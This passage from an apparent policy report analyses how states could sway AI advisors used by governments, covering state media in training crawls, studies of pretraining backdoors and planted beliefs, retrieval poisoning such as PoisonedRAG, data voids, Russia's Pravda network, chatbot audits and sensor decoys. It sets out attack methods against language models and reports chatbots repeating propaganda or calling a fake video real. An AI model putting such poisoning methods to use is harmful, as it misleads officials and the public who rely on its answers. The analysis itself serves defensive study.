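A second audit shows how the choices of independent publishers affect the mixture. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, built a dataset called WorldStateMedia from 118 million state-media pages in FineWeb, a family of open training collections also built from Common Crawl. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, as well as outlets such as Russia's RT. They took each outlet's label from a database called State Media Monitor and grouped the labels into "controlled" and "independent".

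Controlled outlets produced 39 per cent of English-language state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady, and again in 2024, when independent pages fell several-fold and controlled pages changed far less. The 2024 shift has been attributed to publishers blocking web crawlers. A broadcaster may have good reasons to keep AI companies from taking its work, but when it does, pages from governments that leave their sites open make up a larger share of what remains.

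The 93 per cent is a share of state media pages, not of all English pages. State media of every kind made up only 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025, after a peak of about 0.6 per cent in early 2017. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14 per cent of all English pages in 2013 to 0.18 per cent in 2025. Independent state media fell from about 0.22 per cent to 0.01 per cent over the same period, which explains most of the increase in controlled outlets' share of state media. Private newspapers are in neither group, and the authors acknowledge that news pages alone would make a better base for comparison.

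The size of the rise also depends on which year's labels are used. The team applied the 2025 labels to every year, but with the 2022 labels the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent. The results differ partly because the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled in 2025. In the 2025 labels, "controlled" therefore covers broadcasting by the US government as well as by its rivals.

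State media accounts for a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. For Chinese, Li and colleagues found only 0.2 per cent, well below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. Twelve per cent of 1.64 is about 0.2, so the results may agree, although the collections and lists of outlets differ and the match could be a coincidence. If copying is as common in other languages, counts by website understate how much state wording reaches models.

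### Backdoors

Computer scientists have mostly studied deliberate attacks, and for several years they asked what share of the training data an attacker would need to control. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could realistically alter web-scale collections, for example by buying lapsed web addresses that a collection still linked to. They estimated that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia. Other researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of pretraining data could plant several kinds of behaviour in a model. This seemed to protect the largest models, because 0.1 per cent of their pretraining data is a huge amount of text.

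Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with random gibberish into the training data. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of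 the training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have had to place roughly 155,000 documents of that length.

This widely known result shows that a few hundred web pages can corrupt a model in a narrow sense, but changing a model's strategic judgment would be much harder. The trigger was a string unlikely to appear in the clean training text, so nothing in that text contradicted the link between trigger and gibberish, which is probably why so few documents were enough. A claim that state X's naval exercises are routine would have to compete with everything else the model learned about X, including reports of earlier exercises that ended in blockades.

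Nonsense output also would not mislead an official about X's intentions, although it may make him stop trusting his advisor, which some manipulators would welcome. To mislead him, a manipulator would have to plant a behaviour that produces a plausible paragraph suited to his question and to the documents the advisor retrieved that day. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more planted documents. They also tested a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

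They also did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, which every government advisor's model has been through. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text to plant a backdoor in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then put the models through clean post-training, including training on human preferences about safety.

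The backdoor survived, and larger models retained it better. In the largest, 92.7 per cent of test prompts with one kind of trigger produced the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 10.5 per cent for another kind. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only general ability would have had no warning. But the planted behaviour was a single fixed response to a trigger chosen in advance, so X would have to guess the trigger and want the same response every time.

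### Planting a belief

Experiments that plant an opinion or a false fact come closer to what a propagandist wants. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which short passages favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, made up 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the total. The models then gave higher probability to new sentences favouring the chosen company than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Before post-training, the effect was about the same across model sizes, especially at the higher poisoning rates.

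Ordinary instruction training on safety and chat examples then removed much of the effect. The smallest models kept about 40 per cent of it, and those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 per cent. A preference that only shifts probabilities may also never appear in a written answer.

It seems possible to plant false facts too, at least with heavy doses. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested models further pretrained on false statements. The false beliefs carried over to other kinds of task and, though weaker and less stable, to other languages. Early on, the models gave coherent explanations for wrong facts, for example that helium has four protons (it has two). With continued poisoning, their reasoning became repetitive and broke down. A manipulator who uses too much poisoned data may therefore visibly break the model, and a developer would not release it.

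The 2026 experiments found opposite effects of model size. Larger models retained the backdoor more strongly in Hu and colleagues' work but lost more of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' work. One possible explanation is that clean post-training examples never contain the trigger, so nothing in them corrects the backdoor, while many of them involve weighing one thing against another, which could weaken a preference. The results may also differ because the two teams used different poison, post-training and measures. The disagreement matters for governments because a planted narrative looks more like a preference than a backdoor. If Graf and colleagues' trend continued into models hundreds of times larger, post-training would remove most of such a narrative. The commercial audits suggest otherwise if state text is the reason the models answered differently in Chinese and English,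 since those models had been through full post-training.

None of these experiments planted a strategic assessment, such as a view on whether a government would use force, and none used a model of the size officials now consult.

### How useful this route is to a state

X cannot choose when its text takes effect. Months can pass between when a developer stops collecting text and when it releases the model, and a government may keep using the model long after that. Developers also reuse old crawls, so an article from years ago can enter one model after another. X also cannot withdraw the text, so if its official story changes, models will go on learning the old one alongside the new.

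A state that plants text in a web crawl also cannot choose who trains on it, because every developer who uses the crawl gets the same text. Evidence from China suggests that the effect is strongest in the state's own language, which foreign officials are less likely to use. Governments may be more exposed if they work in a language with little text online, or if they share a language with a neighbour whose state media publishes far more than theirs. Waight and colleagues did not test the effect on countries that share a language, because they chose languages used mostly in one country.

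X might achieve a lasting bias in how an advisor describes X's government and its motives. Such a bias would be more like the Concept, the assumption through which Israeli analysts interpreted Egypt's preparations in 1973, than like a planted message such as Garbo's. The odds formula given earlier shows when it would matter. Suppose that neutral training text would lead an advisor to put the odds of a blockade at one to four before seeing current evidence, and that X's narrative lowers them to one to eight. If satellites then show crews loading mines, which is 20 times likelier before a blockade than otherwise, the odds become five to one without the narrative and two and a half to one with it. Both are a clear warning. If the only evidence is an unusual movement of tankers, five times likelier before a blockade, the odds are five to four without the narrative and five to eight with it, and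 the advisor's answer changes from "probably" to "probably not". A language model does not work through this formula, and nobody has measured a shift of this kind. But the example suggests that a bias from training would do most harm months before a crisis, when evidence is weak and officials are deciding whether to watch X at all.

X would have one advantage that Egypt lacked in 1973, because it can question commercial models and see whether their answers have changed. It would learn only about finished models, though, and could not easily tell whether its own articles had caused the change.

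There is little sign so far that states have intentionally planted material in training data. Waight and her co-authors report no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence model output, but they expect that some will. The Pravda network, which publishes in bulk but has few human readers, is the most likely exception.

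## Planting material in the sources an advisor searches

The Pravda network's articles can affect a chatbot's answer without entering its training data. Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question, so they can quote an article within days of its publication. Planting material for these searches is much faster than getting it into training data, and easier to target. An attacker can write a page for one expected question, ask a commercial chatbot that question to see whether the page turns up, and edit or delete the page afterwards.

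On 20 October 2026, during the US midterm campaign, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November, links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. The tools therefore began repeating them within thirteen days.

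### Ranking, selection and summary

An advisor that searches first ranks documents, then selects a few passages, then writes an answer from them.

Ranking starts with an index, a stored copy of everything the system can search. For the open web that is billions of pages, and for a ministry it may be a few thousand files. One common method converts the question and each document into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software then scores each document $d$ against the question $q$:

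$$\text{score}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. It measures how well a document fits the question, not whether the document is true. Web search engines add other signals, such as how many sites link to a page. A manipulator can therefore improve his ranking by covering the exact subject an official will ask about and by linking his sites to one another. He usually has much less control over how many honest documents compete with his.

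In the selection step, the software passes only the best passages to the model, often about ten. It may also leave out sites on a blocklist, drop duplicates or favour well-known publishers. A manipulator can try to get several passages selected by publishing versions of one story on different sites, and can make a new site look like an established newspaper.

When the model writes its summary, the manipulator controls only the wording of his own passages. He gains most if the answer doesn't say where his claim came from, because the official then reads the claim as the advisor's own assessment. Documents can also contain hidden instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user.

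Laboratory work suggests that language models judge sources poorly. In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein collected web pages that disagree on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which side models took after being given them. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Newer models may weigh sources better, but in this experiment a close match to the question, which helps a page get through the ranking step, also made the models more likely to accept its claims.

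The best-known attack on a document collection is PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. For the attack to work, a planted text must rank high enough for the software to select it, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. With five planted texts for each target question, in collections of up to millions of texts, the models gave the chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because nearly all of the other texts were about something else.

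PoisonedRAG had advantages that X would lack. The systems it attacked read only five passages for each question, so planted texts could fill all five places. The researchers knew the questions, most of which had short factual answers, in advance, and they added their texts directly to the collection. X would have to guess what the official will ask, then get its texts past a web search engine or into a closed library. Even in a closed library, one fabricated file among an organisation's internal documents can affect later answers, Ukraine's digital ministry has warned, according to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*. An outsider can seldom add such a file, but staff may upload a report that repeats his claim.

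### Data voids

Planted pages have the most influence on questions about which little reliable material exists, because whatever someone has published dominates the answer. Researchers call such a question a data void. They first used the term for search engines, and chatbots that rely on search engines have the same problem.

In 2025, a journalist at the newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, a pro-Russian Estonian figure, faced a treason charge. ChatGPT repeatedly referred to TASS, the Russian state news agency, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Estonia is a small country and few outlets outside it follow the case in detail, which probably left TASS near the top of the results.

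Data voids exist in large countries too, if the question is narrow enough. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, a reporter asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that the Beacon looks like a local newspaper but has published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The security firm VisionHeight traced it to a group of 37 linked sites, ten of which pose as local news. Nobody has established who runs them, so the case is not evidence of foreign manipulation. It does show that a site with only 16 articles can be cited at the top of an answer about a race that could help decide control of the House of Representatives.

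NPR found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so two companies searching much the same web gave users different sources. This is mildly reassuring for the American military, whose Gemini advisor searches through Google, but Google's tools were among those that repeated the Talarico video's claims.

Before the 2024 U.S. presidential election, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff working in Russia's disinformation network, had websites with names like those of long-established American newspapers. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that chatbots repeated some of the sites' stories.

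A state can also create a data void. In the blockade example, X could close its ports to journalists, order merchant ships to stop broadcasting their positions, and publish daily reports of a routine exercise. This would combine denial with deception, as in the military cases. An official who then asked a web-searching advisor about the ports would get X's account, because the web would contain hardly any other. An intelligence analyst with satellite images would be much harder to fool than a diplomat with only the web.

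### The Pravda network and its purpose

The Pravda network, earlier known as Portal Kombat, is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. According to NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, the network published about 3.6 million items on 150 sites in 2024. The network's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, is a web developer from Crimea.

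Most of what the network publishes is copied. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles from its German edition and found that 80 per cent of the sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram. Some belonged to Russian state media and others to obscure accounts. According to Centrum.cz, which reported her findings, the German edition published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of over 700 a day. By June 2026 the average had fallen to about 100 a day.

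Hardly anyone reads these sites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network was meant for machines, because the sites were so awkward for people to use that automated copying seemed to be their main purpose. The group used the term LLM grooming for publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or cite it. It inferred this purpose from the sites' design and volume. The operators may also publish in bulk to impress their funders, since Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

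The evidence of intent is stronger for another Russian organisation. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. According to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, one project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. Staff were to edit at least 100 items a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Lautman adds in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* that the plans included fake think tanks that would reuse real academic research. Another proposal was a Wikipedia-style site aimed at Armenia before its June 2026 parliamentary election. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked.

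If the documents are genuine, a Kremlin contractor has set out to influence what chatbots say. But most of the documents are proposals, and a contractor has an incentive to promise more than it can deliver.

### Why the audits disagree

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and reported that 33 per cent of the answers repeated them. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 5 per cent of answers supported false claims of this kind. In April 2025 the researchers had asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

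NewsGuard put each story to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. If a chatbot complied with the last, for example by writing an article, NewsGuard counted it as repeating the story. The Harvard audit, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, asked only for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Five of its questions came from NewsGuard, three covered claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked, and five matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

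NewsGuard also tested several chatbots that the Harvard team left out, and a few weak ones could have raised its average. The two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts that leaned towards the false story probably raised it more.

The scoring is harder to compare. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, and that it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard reported debunkings separately, at about 48 per cent of answers, so any such confusion must concern borderline cases, which outsiders cannot check. The Harvard team also reused NewsGuard's stories after NewsGuard's report had made them well known, when chatbots could find the debunking on the web.

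The two studies differ much less on citations than on how many answers endorsed the claims, a figure that depends on how the questions were asked and how the answers were scored. NewsGuard found links to Pravda sites in 56 of 450 answers (12 per cent), and the Harvard audit found them in 34 of 416 (8 per cent).

Pravda citations depended heavily on the question and the chatbot, a pattern that the Harvard average obscures and that matters to anyone planning a manipulation. All 34 citations came in answers to five of the 13 questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. On three of those questions, including one about alleged American weapons laboratories in Armenia, Copilot cited a Pravda site in all eight sessions, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Most of the answers that cited Pravda sites rejected the claim or reported it as unverified, but a third of those that did not back the claim said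 there were "conflicting reports".

The team concluded that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does, because questions on widely covered claims produced no Pravda citations while narrow ones did. That seems right as far as it goes, although the researchers wrote some of the narrow questions to match Pravda stories, which made a match more likely. The two explanations are also compatible, since data voids explain why a chatbot cites a page and grooming concerns why somebody published it. The team argues that an operation aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will fill many data voids without targeting them.

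Data voids do not explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda site. About two-thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited one. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed, but the audit could not show which.

Later audits differ just as widely. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. It reported in October 2025 that about 18 per cent of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions written to elicit pro-Russian material. In 2026 NDR tried 30 questions, and chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in two cases.

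Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 per cent rebutted them. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, found the highest rates, with Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeating contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers out of ten.

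| Audit | Systems | What the questions covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false Pravda stories, each put in three ways | 33% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 4 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 4 | 300 questions on the war in Ukraine | 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state |
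| NDR, 2026 | several | 30 questions | 2 cited Pravda |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | Claims by one sanctioned outfit | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Subjects chosen as data voids | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |

These percentages measure different things, so they do not show whether the problem grew or shrank between 2025 and 2026. Rates are generally low when the questions are ordinary or the press has covered the subject, and high when the auditors look for data voids. GDI's category also includes claims that are contested rather than false. GDI has an interest in the result because it proposes a list of sites for chatbots to exclude.

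The public's exposure seems small. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, or about one for every 900 inhabitants. The estimate multiplies several rough figures, including the share of people who get news from chatbots, so it could be well off. Exposure is hard to measure directly because, as Lawfare points out, a chatbot's false answer leaves no public post for anyone to flag.

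Average exposure among the public is a poor guide to exposure within governments, though. Alyukov and colleagues say an ordinary user will meet this material only after asking a very specific question on a poorly covered subject, and only if the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Asking such questions is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job.

### State media and disputed territory

Li and colleagues used their WorldStateMedia collection to test how models answer when they have to rely on state media. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in English and the claimants' languages. Before each answer, they gave the model the state-media articles that best matched the question, using the same kind of score described earlier.

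The team varied the articles in two ways. In one arrangement, a question in Russian about Crimea drew only on Russian outlets, and in the other it drew on the outlets of every claimant. The articles were also either in English, which states mostly write for foreigners, or in local languages. The team measured bias by how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia:

$$\Delta = \frac{C - N}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the rate of agreement for questions in the language of the country that controls the territory, and $N$ is the average rate for the other claimants' languages. If the answers agree 80 per cent of the time in the controlling country's language and an average of 40 per cent in the others, $\Delta$ is 100 per cent.

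When the models read only English-language articles from the country whose language the question was in, $\Delta$ rose above 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. Articles in the local language had less effect, either because the English articles push the national claim harder or because the models absorb English more readily. The experiment could not separate these explanations. When the models read outlets from all claimants, every model's answers became more consistent and less biased. This setup also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so the answers did not become more accurate.

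On questions asked in English, giving the models Wikipedia articles to read improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, while state media lowered it in eight of 16, made no clear difference in six and raised it in two. But in the training experiments, Chinese state text had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese. Asking in English may therefore protect an American planner less against slanted retrieval than against slanted training data.

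All four models are now old, and two are small. They also had only state media to read, whereas an advisor searching the open web would normally find independent reporting too. The experiment is closest to real use where independent reporting is scarce.

### Counting copies as confirmations

Planted stories can seem more credible through circular reporting, in which several reports repeat one source, as happened with the forged Niger documents. Retrieval software makes this easy because it may select five pages that all copy the same source.

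Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that X has mined a strait, which is odds of one to four. Her advisor finds five reports that it has, and each is three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds formula multiplies her odds by three five times:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{4} \approx 61$$

If the five reports are independent, the odds are 61 to one, a probability of about 98 per cent. If they all come from one source, they should count once, and the odds are three to four, or about 43 per cent.

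Usually she will not know whether the reports are independent, and a small doubt turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose each outlet would carry the story 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, and she sees a one in ten chance that all five outlets copy from one source. The ratio for the whole set of reports is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6^5 + 0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.2^5 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 6.4$$

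and her estimate should be about 62 per cent rather than 98. Five independent outlets would almost never print the same false story by chance, while five copying outlets do so whenever their source does. So if the story is false, copying is by far the likelier reason for the agreement. And if the single source is X's own press office, which would publish the story either way, the reports are worth nothing and she should stay at 20 per cent.

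Copies may sway language models too. In 2023 Jian Xie and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to give the answer supported by more of the passages supplied to them. Removing exact duplicates helps only a little against a network like Pravda, whose translated copies share few words. Links from trusted sites also make the copies look more credible. In 2025 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted almost two thousand Wikipedia links to Pravda sites.

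Copying can mislead even when nobody intends it. Lautman describes a test in which a Ukrainian software engineer asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to draw maps of Ukraine, and all three coloured Crimea as Russian. He traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that lists the peninsula under Russia and that thousands of applications and websites use. Natural Earth's policy is to draw borders according to who controls the territory, which explains the listing without Russian manipulation, although Lautman sees manipulation in it. An official who asked all three chatbots would seem to have three sources, but their answers might all come from the same database entry.

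## Staging physical and electronic signals for machine analysts

Some advisors also use software-written reports based on satellite images, ship and aircraft tracking, radio emissions and social media posts. A rival state can shape these reports by moving a ship, inflating a decoy missile launcher or transmitting a false position, because the software describes whatever it detects.

### From sensor to sentence

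Suppose an official who fears that state X will blockade its neighbour asks how many minelayers X has in port. A satellite photographs the harbour. A detection program, trained on labelled pictures, marks everything that looks like a ship and gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. The software drops labels that score below a chosen threshold. It then combines the remaining detections with ship-tracking signals and radio emissions, estimates which come from the same vessel, and writes one record for each vessel. Software also sorts social media posts by place and subject and summarises them. The language model receives the results as text, such as "17 minelayers in port".

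Suppose the harbour holds 400 vessels, ten of them minelayers. The program recognises nine of the ten and mislabels 2 per cent of the other 390, or about eight, as minelayers. It therefore reports 17, and almost half are wrong. An analyst looking at the pictures might notice that several of the 17 are blurred or half hidden by a crane, but the sentence that reaches the model leaves this out, so the count looks more certain than it is. The model may then recommend sending warships, on the sensible ground that no navy gathers 17 minelayers for an exercise.

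Engineers could pass the scores along with the labels, and some probably do. Whether Maven gives them to its language model is not public. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern image classifiers are often more confident than they are accurate, so the scores are also an imperfect guide. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) worries that the speed and polish of such platforms will persuade commanders that they understand what they are looking at. He cites no test of this, but the harbour example suggests how it could happen.

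A deceiver makes these errors much more common. Suppose that in testing a program reports a launcher at 90 per cent of sites that have one and at 5 per cent of sites that don't. A report is then 18 times likelier if the launcher is real. Now X puts decoys at 30 per cent of its empty sites, and each decoy fools the program 80 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.9}{0.275} \approx 3.3$$

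The program works exactly as well as it did in testing, but its reports are much weaker evidence. An advisor that relies on the test figures will trust those reports too much.

### Chinese writing on counter-AI warfare

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), openly discusses this kind of deception. It calls this "counter-AI warfare" and divides it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. Attacks on data include feeding junk data into an enemy's systems and using coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar signature, heat and even engine vibration of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, for example by sending it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to flooding the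 battlefield with electromagnetic noise to waste the enemy's computing capacity. The official newspaper PLA Daily argued in May 2025 that the surest way to "break intelligence" was to attack all three together.

*PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) identifies the article as a PLA Daily piece on counter-AI operations by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, published on 20 May 2025. Its short summary is less specific, describing a call to anticipate and disrupt the algorithms of opponents such as the United States, so the details of the three targets rest on Defense One's reading. Much of the article's content also predates AI. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *How to Challenge China's Military Deception Tactics* notes that Chinese joint doctrine already promotes feints and false signals, and that air force and navy manuals stress camouflage and decoys.

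PLA writers also worry about being deceived. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, and 40 proposed using it to help commanders make decisions. Some writers wanted language models to extract intelligence from open sources, but others conceded that an enemy's camouflage and deception leave a mixture of true and false data that is hard to check. Even so, the PLA has requested such systems. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found procurement requests for systems that would use open-source data to support strategic decisions.

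Defense One describes Chinese forces staging signals in an exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army paper from T2COM, describes Zhurihe as China's largest training base and its counterpart to the US Army's National Training Center. In the exercise, a Blue force fired on Red artillery at night and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began moving to avoid return fire, the umpires stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander had set out decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real units. Blue gave away its positions by firing on them.

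Defense One gives neither a date nor a source for the exercise, and no second account has turned up. It also doesn't explain how Blue's AI-assisted targeting worked, whether people approved the targets, or how Blue would have done without AI, so it is unclear how much of the mistake was the software's. Red presumably knew roughly what sensors Blue had, which a wartime enemy might not. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that a US Army brigade did something similar in 2025 with inflatable guns and false radio signals, and that its opponents also attacked and exposed themselves. So the tactic works in exercises, whether or not it is part of Chinese doctrine.

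There is less evidence of wider Chinese capability. Defense One reports that an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in 2023, and that Chinese companies advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and camouflage that works against radar, infrared and the eye. A January 2026 People's Daily article, summarised in English by Chinascope, claims that AI-driven electronic warfare is moving from theory to deployment. Yet Morris and colleagues were struck by how frankly PLA writers described the force's trouble with incompatible equipment, separated data systems and officers who understand little about data. The PLA may still be good at corrupting another military's data, since inflatable decoys do not need a data network. But no public evidence shows it deceiving a foreign military's AI.

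The PLA may also stage its accounts of itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* found that official reports did not match the vehicles on display, and suggested that the PLA was deliberately releasing misleading information. If so, foreign AI advisors that look up Chinese capabilities will retrieve the misleading information too.

### False signals in open-source information

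Most large ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Shore stations, satellites and volunteers collect these messages, and websites publish them. The system does not verify that a message is true or came from the ship it names.

In June 2021 public trackers showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and sailing almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched older records and found nearly a hundred sets of false tracks since 2020. They involved warships from Russia, the United States and several other European countries, and nobody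 has proved who created them.

The false tracks probably fooled no navy about its own ships. They are a bigger problem for a third country whose AI advisor takes in ship data automatically, or for anyone who later counts NATO warships' approaches to Crimea. Within a week of the false voyage, Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A program that stored both tracks would have recorded two approaches. The webcams exposed the false track because whoever made it did not control them, which fits R. V. Jones's rule about independent channels.

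A deceiver can also put misleading signals into public data without faking them. Before American B-2 bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, amateur flight trackers and news outlets followed the real positions of other B-2s flying west over the Pacific. The strike force had flown east with little radio contact. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the western group was a decoy.

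Fabricated images have become common in wartime. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the three most viewed fake videos that BBC Verify found had more than 100 million views together. One AI-generated video it examined showed trucks carrying missiles out of a mountainside while rocks moved by themselves. Some X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether the video was real, and Grok insisted that it was. Grok is not a military analyst, but this is a documented case of a language model identifying a staged battlefield scene as real when an attentive viewer could tell it was fake.

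Satellite pictures are no safer than video, though many people trust them more. In March 2026 the Tehran Times published "before and after" images appearing to show a wrecked American radar in Qatar. AFP reported that the picture was an altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people circulated an image of an Indian fighter supposedly damaged at Adampur air base. Damien Symon, who analyses satellite images for the public, said it was a genuine picture, taken before the conflict, of a different aircraft undergoing maintenance. A tool for detecting AI-generated images would not have flagged it, because only the caption was false.

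### Decoys and concealment in Ukraine

*Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how drones, satellites and radio receivers watch the front in Ukraine so closely that detection often brings immediate attack. This makes hiding harder but decoys more useful, because an enemy who fires immediately has less time to check the target. Russia regarded HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, as a top threat and used expensive ballistic and cruise missiles against it. Ukraine responded by building wooden and inflatable copies, according to the Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024), which relayed Western reports.

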